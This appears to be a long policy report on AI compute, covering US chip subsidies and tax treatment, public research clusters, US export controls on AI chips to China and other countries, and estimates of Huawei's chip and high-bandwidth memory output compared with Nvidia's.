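The best-known American subsidy for chips is the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which set aside $39 billion for factories. The four companies in the first table now spend that much every three weeks. But the money went to a part of the supply chain where the United States was weak. TSMC received $6.6 billion for its Arizona plants, which began volume production in late 2024 and made their first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in October 2025. The wafer still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. SK Hynix received an award of up to $458 million for a memory packaging plant in Indiana, which it planned to open in 2028. The Act has brought some AI chip production to the United States, but the country still depends on Taiwan and South Korea.

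In August 2025 the government turned part of this programme into a shareholding by agreeing to buy 9.9 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion, at $20.47 a share, which was below the market price. It used money already committed, with $5.7 billion from CHIPS Act grants that Intel had won but not yet received and $3.2 billion from a programme for secure military chips. Intel's processors run alongside AI chips in many servers, but it doesn't make a leading AI chip, so the stake has added little to the compute available to developers. It would add more if Intel won large orders to manufacture other companies' AI chips.

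In January 2026 President Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced AI chips but exempted chips for US data centres, research, start-ups and public bodies. The tariff therefore applied mainly to chips passing through the country on their way to China. Because most AI chips come from abroad, the exemptions kept American compute cheap, but they also removed most of the protection the tariff might have given domestic chip factories.

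The government has also offered land. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites for private data centres: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. The department hoped to have data centres running there by the end of 2027. None of the five largest AI data centres known to Epoch AI is on any of these sites.

The government is a small customer. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The combined maximum of $800 million would cover about a week of Anthropic's spending on compute and related infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

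A change in tax law probably matters more to the companies than any of these purchases. Since 2025 a company can again deduct the full cost of new servers from its taxable profit in the year it buys them, instead of over about six tax years under the ordinary schedule. This saves the same total tax, but sooner. At the 21 percent corporate tax rate and an interest rate of 8 percent, the earlier deduction is worth about $2.60 for every $100 of servers. On $400 billion of servers a year that would be about $10 billion, more than the government paid for its Intel shares. Many states also exempt data centre equipment from sales tax, which saves another $6 per $100 at a rate of 6 percent.

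### Compute for those who cannot pay

None of this helps a university laboratory that needs a few hundred chips. In 2023 a federal task force proposed a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) to give researchers access to computing power, data and software, at an estimated cost of $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic research, started a pilot in January 2024 without a budget on that scale. The pilot relied on existing public supercomputers and on gifts from companies, including $30 million in support from Nvidia and $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. By mid-2025 it had served more than 400 research teams. The NSF then offered up to $35 million over five years for an organisation to run a permanent version. This money covers administration, so the chips have to come from other sources.

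The pilot has no single stock of chips to count, but Horizon, a supercomputer that the NSF has funded separately at the University of Texas at Austin, gives an idea of the scale. It is designed to have 4,000 Blackwell chips. If the NSF divided them among 400 teams, each would have ten. Ten chips are enough to study an existing model or train a small one, which is what most academic projects need, but far too few to train a frontier model.

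The Genesis Mission is larger and has a different purpose. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025, directing the Department of Energy to connect the supercomputers and scientific data of its 17 national laboratories and use AI to speed up research in fields such as fusion and materials. The order supplied no money, but the department announced more than $320 million in related investments the next month. The mission's potential users include about 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff.

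The largest machine connected with the mission is Solstice, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. It is planned to have 100,000 Blackwell chips, and the department announced it in October 2025 as a partnership with Nvidia and Oracle. The table compares the planned sizes of Solstice and Horizon with those of two private clusters. The figures for the public machines assume that each chip performs like those at Abilene, and the last column assumes 40 percent utilisation throughout.

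| Cluster | Who it is for | H100-equivalents | Days for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon (planned size) | academic researchers | about 10,000 | 290 |
| Solstice (planned size) | national laboratories and partners | about 255,000 | 11 |
| Abilene | OpenAI | about 1,020,000 | 3 |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI, Anthropic and others | about 1,475,000 | 2 |

Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, has nearly six times Solstice's planned capacity, based on the figure in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. SpaceXAI as a whole expected to have about 1.44 million GPUs running by the end of 2026 (Morales, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*). Solstice could in principle train a model near the frontier, but the department would have to stop most other work on it for over a week, and do so again for every experiment that a final run requires.

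### Does the state underwrite the boom?

Observers disagree about whether American compute is simply the product of a market or whether the state quietly carries part of the risk. The amounts favour the market view, since federal grants, shareholdings and purchases come to a small fraction of what private companies spend in one year. Investors, not a government agency, chose to take the risk of providing OpenAI with a million H100-equivalents at Abilene, and in October and November they showed that they could withdraw support when they disliked the terms. If lenders believed that Washington would rescue Oracle or OpenAI, Oracle should have been able to borrow cheaply without selling $10 billion of new shares.

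Those who see the industry as state-backed say grants are the wrong thing to count, because tax rules, tariff exemptions and permits don't appear as spending on AI but affect what every data centre costs and how soon it opens. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the government to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centres. At that rate the credit would be worth up to $11 billion at Abilene alone. The next month OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could make borrowing for chips cheaper, but she withdrew the remark after criticism. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said OpenAI did not want such guarantees, and David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout.

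A government might find it hard to keep that promise in a crisis. The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers, chipmakers and data centre operators together are borrowing more than the governments of some large advanced economies, including Britain's. If borrowers on that scale collapsed, pension funds, insurers and banks that never chose to invest in OpenAI would lose money, and officials would be under pressure to help, as they were with the banks in 2008. Investors may count on this help even though no law or contract guarantees it, but Oracle's experience suggests that they don't count on it much.

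On the evidence so far, American developers have paid for their compute mainly with private capital, and federal policy has made it somewhat cheaper and quicker to build. The government has supplied very little of the money. It could still bear some of the losses, but nobody can tell how much until a large borrower fails.

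## How do US export controls decide who may buy or rent AI chips?

The US government pays for little of American compute, but it has a lot of power over who else may buy the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs most US export controls. It decides which chips need a licence, and for which countries and buyers. Since November 2026, its licences have also affected who may rent chips in a foreign data centre.

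### How American law applies to a chip made in Taiwan

American law applies to an Nvidia chip sent from a TSMC factory to a data centre in Malaysia, even if it never enters the United States. The foreign direct product rule covers goods made abroad if their makers used certain American technology, software or machinery. Every leading AI chip meets that test, because TSMC's factories contain American machines and chip designers use American design software. A company that breaks the rules risks fines, prosecution or a place on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. TSMC has a strong reason to comply, because it could not run its factories for long without American suppliers.

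Whether a sale needs a licence depends mainly on how fast the chip is, where it is going and where the buyer has its headquarters. BIS measures speed as total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 working with 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, and 16-bit numbers give the same result. The strictest controls start at a TPP of 4,800.

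The controls also cover some slower chips based on their performance density, which is total processing performance (TPP) divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 needs an export licence for China if its density is 5.92 or more. National Law Review explains that without this test, a buyer could get around the limit by combining many small chips.

BIS sorts destination countries into groups. The most restricted for AI chips is D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran. BIS treats Macau the same way and counts Hong Kong as part of China. The headquarters test extends these limits to companies headquartered in these places when they operate elsewhere. A Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, needs a licence just as ByteDance does in Beijing.

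An exporter that needs a licence may still get one, depending partly on how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews the application. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses an application unless there is a strong reason to approve it, while under "case-by-case review" it has no default answer. Several of the rule changes since 2022 have moved exports from one kind of review to the other.

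### Thresholds and the chips designed to fit them

BIS introduced the first controls on 7 October 2022, covering advanced AI chips, computers containing them and chipmaking equipment, as BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) recounts. At first, exporting an AI chip to China required a licence only if the chip was both very fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links than its restricted chips but about the same arithmetic speed, and sold them legally in China.

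A second set of rules took effect on 17 November 2023. BIS replaced the link-speed test with the density test, which stopped sales of the A800 and H800. It also introduced the headquarters test, which required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China or another restricted country, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. BIS extended licence requirements to other destinations, many of them in the Middle East and Central Asia, but not to India.

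Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the new limits, with a TPP of about 2,400 and a density of about 2.9. Its arithmetic speed was 15 percent of an H100's, but it could read its memory faster, which made it useful for inference. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, and Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion. In July the government promised to grant the licences, and in August President Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from these sales. BIS did not change any published threshold in those months, so nobody could have predicted either decision from the regulations.

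### The AI Diffusion Rule and India's quota

In January 2025, in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency, BIS issued a much broader rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export the most advanced chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on the country and the buyer, as Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains. The rule also covered the trained parameters of some of the most capable closed models. It sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies faced few limits, China and other embargoed countries remained almost shut out, and most of the world, including India, was in the middle tier.

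Each country in the middle tier was to have a quota of 790 million TPP through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. A licence for an ordinary company would count against the host country's quota, according to BIS's answers to exporters' questions. A data centre operator that passed a security review would get its own allocation. The largest cloud companies could apply for a worldwide approval that didn't count against national quotas, but they could keep no more than 7 percent of their AI compute in any one middle-tier country. Small orders needed no licence. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, by the law firm Wiley, puts the limit for these at 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year, or about 1,700 H100s.

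If India had put 50,000 H100s on one site, they could have completed the 10^26 FLOP run described earlier in about two months, so the quota would not have ruled out training a single model near the 2026 frontier. But the quota had to last three years and serve every ordinary buyer in India. The Indian government's subsidised pool alone would use about three quarters of the quota if each GPU counts as one H100.

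The AI Diffusion Rule never took effect in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department told its enforcement officers to ignore it, according to Kirkland & Ellis (2025). Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* reports that critics had argued such broad limits would push buyers towards America's competitors. Companies with data centre projects in India, Malaysia and Brazil had also lobbied against the rule, according to National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*.

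The withdrawal returned India to its earlier position, with no national quota and no general licence requirement for AI chips. But the Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, and during that time anyone planning a large data centre in India depended on an American promise not to enforce it.

### Selling the H200 to China

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 computes as fast as the H100 but has more and faster memory. Unlike the H20, it is well suited to training large models. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X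 meet both conditions, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which American developers were already installing in large numbers, do not.

Applicants had to meet a long list of conditions. They had to certify that the exports would not delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity needed for one. Shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer had to screen its own customers, and the exporter had to list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places. Samples from every shipment also had to be tested in the United States by an independent American laboratory.

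The chips must enter the United States for testing, which lets the government collect the 25 percent tariff described earlier. An H200 bound for Shanghai therefore goes from Taiwan to the United States and then to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the government taxes the chips as imports.

Only buyers inside China qualified for the easier review of H200 exports. A Chinese company such as Alibaba that wanted the chips for a data centre in Malaysia still faced a presumption of denial, although American officials could inspect a site there far more easily than one in China.

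The US government approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data centre products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That would buy about 70,000 chips at the H100's launch price.

Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. Nvidia's sales forecast for the next quarter includes none of them, although the US government had approved the exports (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). Kress didn't explain the decision or say whether it was permanent. China had been restricting imports of the chips, so its policy may be as much a cause as US policy.

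Reuters had also reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, awaiting Beijing's approval to enter the mainland. This is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's figures, because at the H100's launch price the chips would be worth about $20 billion, more than eight times Nvidia's licensed sales for the quarter. Nvidia may still own most of them or have sold many in earlier quarters, or the number may be too high. If the number is right, these chips could add about 30 percent to the roughly 2 million H100-equivalents that China had at the end of 2025.

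### The argument over H200 sales

Supporters of the sales want Chinese developers to keep depending on American technology. Most AI software runs best on Nvidia chips, and moving it to Huawei's takes months of engineering. If Chinese companies can buy Nvidia chips, they have less reason to switch, and their money pays for Nvidia's research instead of Huawei's. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, similarly argued in BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

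Opponents reply that Chinese developers have talent and money but not enough computing power, so every chip sold to them narrows the American lead. They estimate that the January rule would allow up to one million H200s. The cap is half the number shipped to American customers, so this estimate implies that Nvidia had shipped two million H200s to them. One million H200s would have increased China's compute by half, and could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about three days if one developer had them all on one site. Opponents also estimate that three million H200s would exceed China's own output until 2028 or 2029, but that is three times the estimated cap, so the comparison applies to a looser policy than the one BIS adopted.

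The effect of H200 sales depends largely on whether Chinese buyers would choose H200s instead of Chinese chips or in addition to them. If China's factories already sell every AI chip they can make, imported H200s add to the country's total supply. If the factories could make more but lack customers, American sales would take business from Huawei and might slow its progress, as Nvidia hopes.

The dependence argument also works only if Chinese companies expect to keep buying. By November 2026, the US government had banned the H20 and then allowed it, and Nvidia had started selling the H200 and then stopped. A sensible buyer would take whatever Nvidia chips it could get while preparing its software for Huawei's. Nvidia's recent sales have also fallen far short of the opponents' largest estimates so far, with tens of thousands of chips sold rather than a million.

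### Chinese companies outside China

A Chinese company could also use controlled chips by owning or renting them abroad. Since November 2023, sellers had needed a licence to supply the chips to Chinese-owned companies abroad, but the withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule left some unsure whether they still did. The rule had moved the licence requirement for the most powerful chips into a new section of the regulations, and BIS had then announced that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that sellers still needed a licence to supply a Chinese-owned company anywhere outside the United States. Data centres already using such chips in good faith could keep using them "until further notice".

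The controls treated renting differently from buying. In 2009 BIS had decided that supplying computing power over the internet was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer that could not buy a Blackwell chip could therefore legally rent thousands of them in Malaysia.

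BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, on 19 November 2026, although the public may comment until 19 January 2027. Anyone who ships advanced chips, or transfers them within a country, now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another embargoed country. Under US export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is very likely, so a seller can't avoid the requirement just by not asking. The rule still doesn't treat renting as an export.

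"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s, which would take more than ten years to complete a 10^26 FLOP run. The limit applies to a single data centre or to a group of data centres that share resources and balance work as a unified whole. A Chinese company might still rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites and use them to serve users, but it would struggle to train a large model that way.

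If a data centre takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips, BIS treats that change of use as needing a licence too. Sites that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Because they already have their chips, the main threat is that they will not get any more. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about the legality of these earlier arrangements open to challenge.

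The November rule allows some renting. BIS will review applications to rent chips case by case, a more lenient standard than the presumption of denial for Chinese companies that want to own chips abroad. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a user sees. ByteDance could therefore rent a large cluster abroad to run TikTok's feed. But the same chips can train a language model at other times, and detecting this would depend on the data centre's owner.

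The rule's second part now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted to forbidden buyers. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft can therefore import chips for a Malaysian data centre without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The exemption keeps most of the chips with companies that the US government can easily investigate, and gives American cloud companies an advantage.

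BIS also tightened a January 2025 rule that requires chip manufacturers and packaging companies to assume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise. The rule covers chips from the 16- and 14-nanometre generations onward, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. Designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips now have fewer ways to overcome this assumption, which makes it harder to use a front company to get chips made by TSMC.

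The table sets out how these rules apply to a few possible transactions.

| Transaction | Position from 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| H200s sent from the United States to a company in China | licence needed; case-by-case review if the exporter meets the January conditions |
| Blackwell chips sent to a company in China | licence needed; presumption of denial |
| H200s sold to a Chinese-owned company in Malaysia | licence needed; presumption of denial |
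| Chips for a data centre anywhere that rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies | licence needed; case-by-case review |
| Chips for a Malaysian company's own use in Malaysia | licence needed |
| Chips for an American company's own use in Malaysia | no licence; the exporter files reports |
| Chips for an Indian company's own use in India | no licence |

### India's position

India benefits from this rule mainly because it is neither one of the five named countries nor in the older country groups for which BIS restored licence requirements. The rule also formally removes the Diffusion Rule, including the quota that would have applied to India. An Indian company can therefore buy as many Nvidia chips for use in India as it can pay for, as long as it is not Chinese-owned or on a restricted list.

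The restrictions on Chinese customers still apply to data centres in India. If an operator in Mumbai wants to rent 2,000 H100s to a Chinese developer, its supplier needs a licence. An Indian company that builds in Singapore also needs one, because only American companies have the exemption. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS has warned that it may restrict countries that tolerate evasion, so India's position depends partly on how well Indian companies check their customers.

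India has signed agreements with the United States on AI supply chains, but none of them guarantees it chips. In February 2026 it joined Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains. On 15 November it signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States and eight other countries. The declaration covers semiconductors, minerals, energy and manufacturing, according to Outlook India's *India Joins US-Led San Francisco Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The declaration does not grant automatic access to controlled technology, according to Makhana Mornings' *India’s new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026). Singapore also signed it, and the next day BIS filed the rule that named Singapore as a diversion risk.

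### Can the government enforce its rules?

BIS has few staff for this work. In 2024 it had roughly 600 employees to control exports of everything from chips to aircraft parts, and in 2025 a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands of licence applications were waiting, and one official called it the longest backlog in more than thirty years. BIS expected the H200 rule to add about 100 applications a year. The November rule could add many more, since it covers most imports of advanced chips into five countries and every large data centre with Chinese customers.

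Private companies are therefore responsible for much of the checking. Chip sellers, data centres and factories must find out who owns their customers and what those customers do with the chips. A company that asks too few questions may make more sales, and BIS has few officers to detect such lapses.

The investigation of Megaspeed shows how slowly the government can act. The Singapore company rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers, and American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed a month later. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, which was still open in November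 2026, when Huang resigned from Nvidia after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive.

An agency with enough investigators can still do nothing if its political leaders value a trade truce more than strict export controls. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a quarrel with China, and added that he understood both sides.

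This dispute probably explains why BIS (2026), in announcing the November rule, described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. BIS staff must still process the licences and investigate violations, even when the Treasury and the National Security Council write the rule.

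Congress may give the controls a firmer legal basis. The House of Representatives has passed a bill that would extend export controls to remote access, so BIS could regulate the rental of chips as well as their shipment. Senate bills would let Congress review licences for China, have the Commerce Department track chips after sale, and press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American controls on chipmaking equipment.

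In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed firms, to stop those firms from buying through new subsidiaries. It suspended this rule in November 2025 as part of the trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027, about five weeks before foreign data centres with Chinese customers must have their licences.

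## How many AI chips can China make for itself?

Chinese companies design competent AI chips but struggle to manufacture them in large numbers. In a September 2026 study, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese designer, will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much slower, so their combined computing power is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. About a third of Huawei's chips contain foreign memory.

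Huawei's Chinese competitors include Cambricon, Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head, Biren, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX. US rules stop TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies, so these designers depend on Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading contract chipmaker. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, describe 15 companies competing for SMIC's most advanced production lines. The main Chinese supplier of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), is only starting to make it.

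### Printing the processor

Export controls keep ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines out of China. SMIC has older machines, whose light has a wavelength about 14 times longer and cannot print the finest patterns in one exposure. SMIC therefore splits a dense pattern into several sparser ones and prints them in turn on the same layer, a technique called multipatterning. Each exposure has to line up with the last to within a few nanometres. The extra steps take up machine time, raise the cost and create more chances for a defect.

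SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre. The TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips fits 224 million, and Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep a twofold lead until at least 2030. SMIC is still improving. A teardown of a Huawei phone chip showed denser circuits than before but a large remaining gap in energy efficiency (Lee 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*).

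Defects hurt AI chips more than phone chips because AI chips are bigger. A die is a single piece of silicon cut from the wafer, and the yield is the share of dies that work. If defects fall at random, a simple formula gives the yield:

yield = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)

If 70 percent of phone dies measuring 137 square millimetres work, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect rate. Huawei's 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and 18 percent of dies that size would work. Its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, and 35 percent would work. Real yields can be higher, because designers can switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reported yields below 50 percent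 for SMIC's 7-nanometre process and 90 percent for TSMC's.

Huawei's new chip, the Ascend 950, is slower by the usual measure than its old one, the 910C, because its dies are smaller. The 950 has about half the computing power of an H100, while the 910C has about three quarters. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire takes this as a sign that SMIC had made few of the earlier chips. TSMC made almost three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024 for front companies that passed them to Huawei, enough for nearly 1.5 million 910Cs. Huawei's output from 2023 to 2025 therefore overstates what Chinese factories could make alone.

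### The memory shortage

CXMT is the world's fourth-largest maker of ordinary computer memory, with 10 percent of global revenue, but HBM is much harder to make. One bad die or connection can ruin a whole stack. Only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's HBM3E, an advanced type, is usable, compared with about 70 percent at South Korea's SK Hynix, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). In testing, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like the previous generation of SK Hynix's memory. CXMT decided to start production anyway because Chinese chip designers could not get enough HBM elsewhere.

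Until 2026, Chinese firms relied largely on stockpiled foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They bought about 13 million stacks before US restrictions took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. Huawei has already asked some customers to find their own memory for its next chip, according to a report in The Information cited by Stan (2026) in *HBM smuggling*. Huawei also advertises its own HBM, but no outsider has identified the manufacturer, and no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November, according to Downing (2026) in *China's memory giants have a record year*.

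The shortage has pushed up prices. Reuters' *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reported that the Ascend 950DT, the version of the 950 with HBM, cost more than 250,000 yuan ($37,000) in September, 20 to 50 percent more than two months earlier. Epoch AI's comparison of value for money had assumed a price of $20,000. The same comparison puts Nvidia's B300 at about $40,000, so a Chinese buyer pays almost as much as a B300 costs for a chip with about a seventh of its peak speed on 4-bit numbers and half its memory speed.

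Liang and Li consider SMIC's capacity the most immediate limit on Chinese AI chips, while Epoch AI thinks memory is. The evidence from 2025 supports Epoch AI's view. McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could have had up to 1.5 million dies that year but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips for lack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI later put the number finished at about 800,000, but Huawei relied on foreign HBM to make them. SMIC's capacity could still become the tighter limit as CXMT expands. Epoch AI's forecasts for Huawei would then be too high, because they assume enough processors for all the memory.

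### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's production by working out how much memory Huawei can get from each source, assigning it to the chips that can use it, and converting the result into H100-equivalents. The 950PR, a version of the 950 with slower, more plentiful memory, is meant for the first stage of inference, when a model reads the user's request. The last column of the table shows the number of each type of chip multiplied by that chip's peak speed.

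| Chip and source of its memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR, slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C, foreign HBM from the stockpile or smugglers | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT, Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT, smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 | about 870,000 |

Epoch AI's own total is slightly higher, at 880,000, against 23 million for Nvidia. The amounts of smuggled memory are close to guesses. The estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM now looks too high, since CXMT was only preparing limited production of HBM3E in late October. Without those chips, Huawei's share would still be about 3.3 percent. The most favourable figures in Epoch AI's range would raise it to only 6 percent.

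For 2028, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would produce about 1 percent as much compute as Nvidia if it used only Chinese HBM. This seems to mean that Huawei's share will fall from 4 percent to 1 percent while its memory supply improves. But the 4 percent includes chips with foreign HBM and the 950PR, which has no HBM at all, and the 1 percent leaves them out. Counting only chips with Chinese HBM in both years, Huawei's share doubles from about 0.5 percent to 1 percent:

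| Chips with Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Nvidia's advantage in total compute | about 200 times | about 100 times |

The total is the product of the two rows above it. CXMT plans to devote many more wafers to HBM and should waste fewer of them, so the memory gap shrinks to less than a sixth of its original size. But over the same period Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's, and each gigabyte of Nvidia's memory serves a much faster processor, which cancels most of the gain.

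Huawei's actual share in 2028 could be higher, because it can keep selling chips with slower memory and may obtain more foreign HBM. If smugglers brought in ten times as much HBM as Huawei could get from Chinese factories, an implausible trade worth over $40 billion, Huawei's output would reach about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

Under very generous assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Epoch AI estimates that China could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be at least six times China's entire stock at the end of 2025, but less than a fifth of what Nvidia may produce in 2028.

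Huawei's Ascend 960DT chip is now due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, according to Ma (2026), in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*, an article in the state-run Global Times. Huawei now aims for a sevenfold gain in speed over two generations, partly by designing the chips for less precise numbers, which need less silicon per calculation. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, took the new plans into account and still expect Huawei to stay around four years behind Nvidia until 2030.

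Huawei plans to stack two layers of logic in its AI chips from 2030, using a method it calls LogicFolding. This would fit more transistors into the same area without better lithography. Huawei is trying it first on phone chips, which are small and run cool. A stacked chip is usable only if both layers work. At the defect rate in the earlier example, about half of the stacked phone chips would be usable, but only 1 or 2 percent of stacks made from 800-square-millimetre dies would be. Huawei will therefore need far better yields before 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack logic in 2028, using a denser process.

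### Many weak chips in one system

Huawei also makes up for slow chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips in one rack, and any chip can send data to any other at full speed. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks. Based on the specifications Blablová and Rahman list, it has about 1.8 times the peak speed of 72 Nvidia B200s, but its chips draw about 3.7 times as much power. The optical links between its racks use additional power.

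The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is due at the end of 2026 and can hold 8,192 chips, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in a SuperPoD. Huawei cannot give every pair of chips a full-speed connection at this size, so data travelling between distant chips has to share links with other traffic. Programmers must therefore arrange a model so that the chips that exchange the most data are close together, or much of the system will sit idle. A full SuperPoD of 950DTs equals only about 4,100 H100s in peak speed and would need almost two years for the 10^26 FLOP training run described earlier, so a frontier developer would have to join many SuperPoDs together.

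Software makes it harder to switch from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, dates from 2007. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is newer, and developers complain of crashes and poor documentation. Huawei sends engineers to large customers to move their programs over, but they could not get a training run of DeepSeek's R2 model to finish on Ascend chips. The Ascend 950 can run code written in a style closer to Nvidia's, which should make moving programs easier. Epoch AI expects CANN to improve as Chinese developers who cannot buy Nvidia chips report its faults.

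### Horinger seen from above

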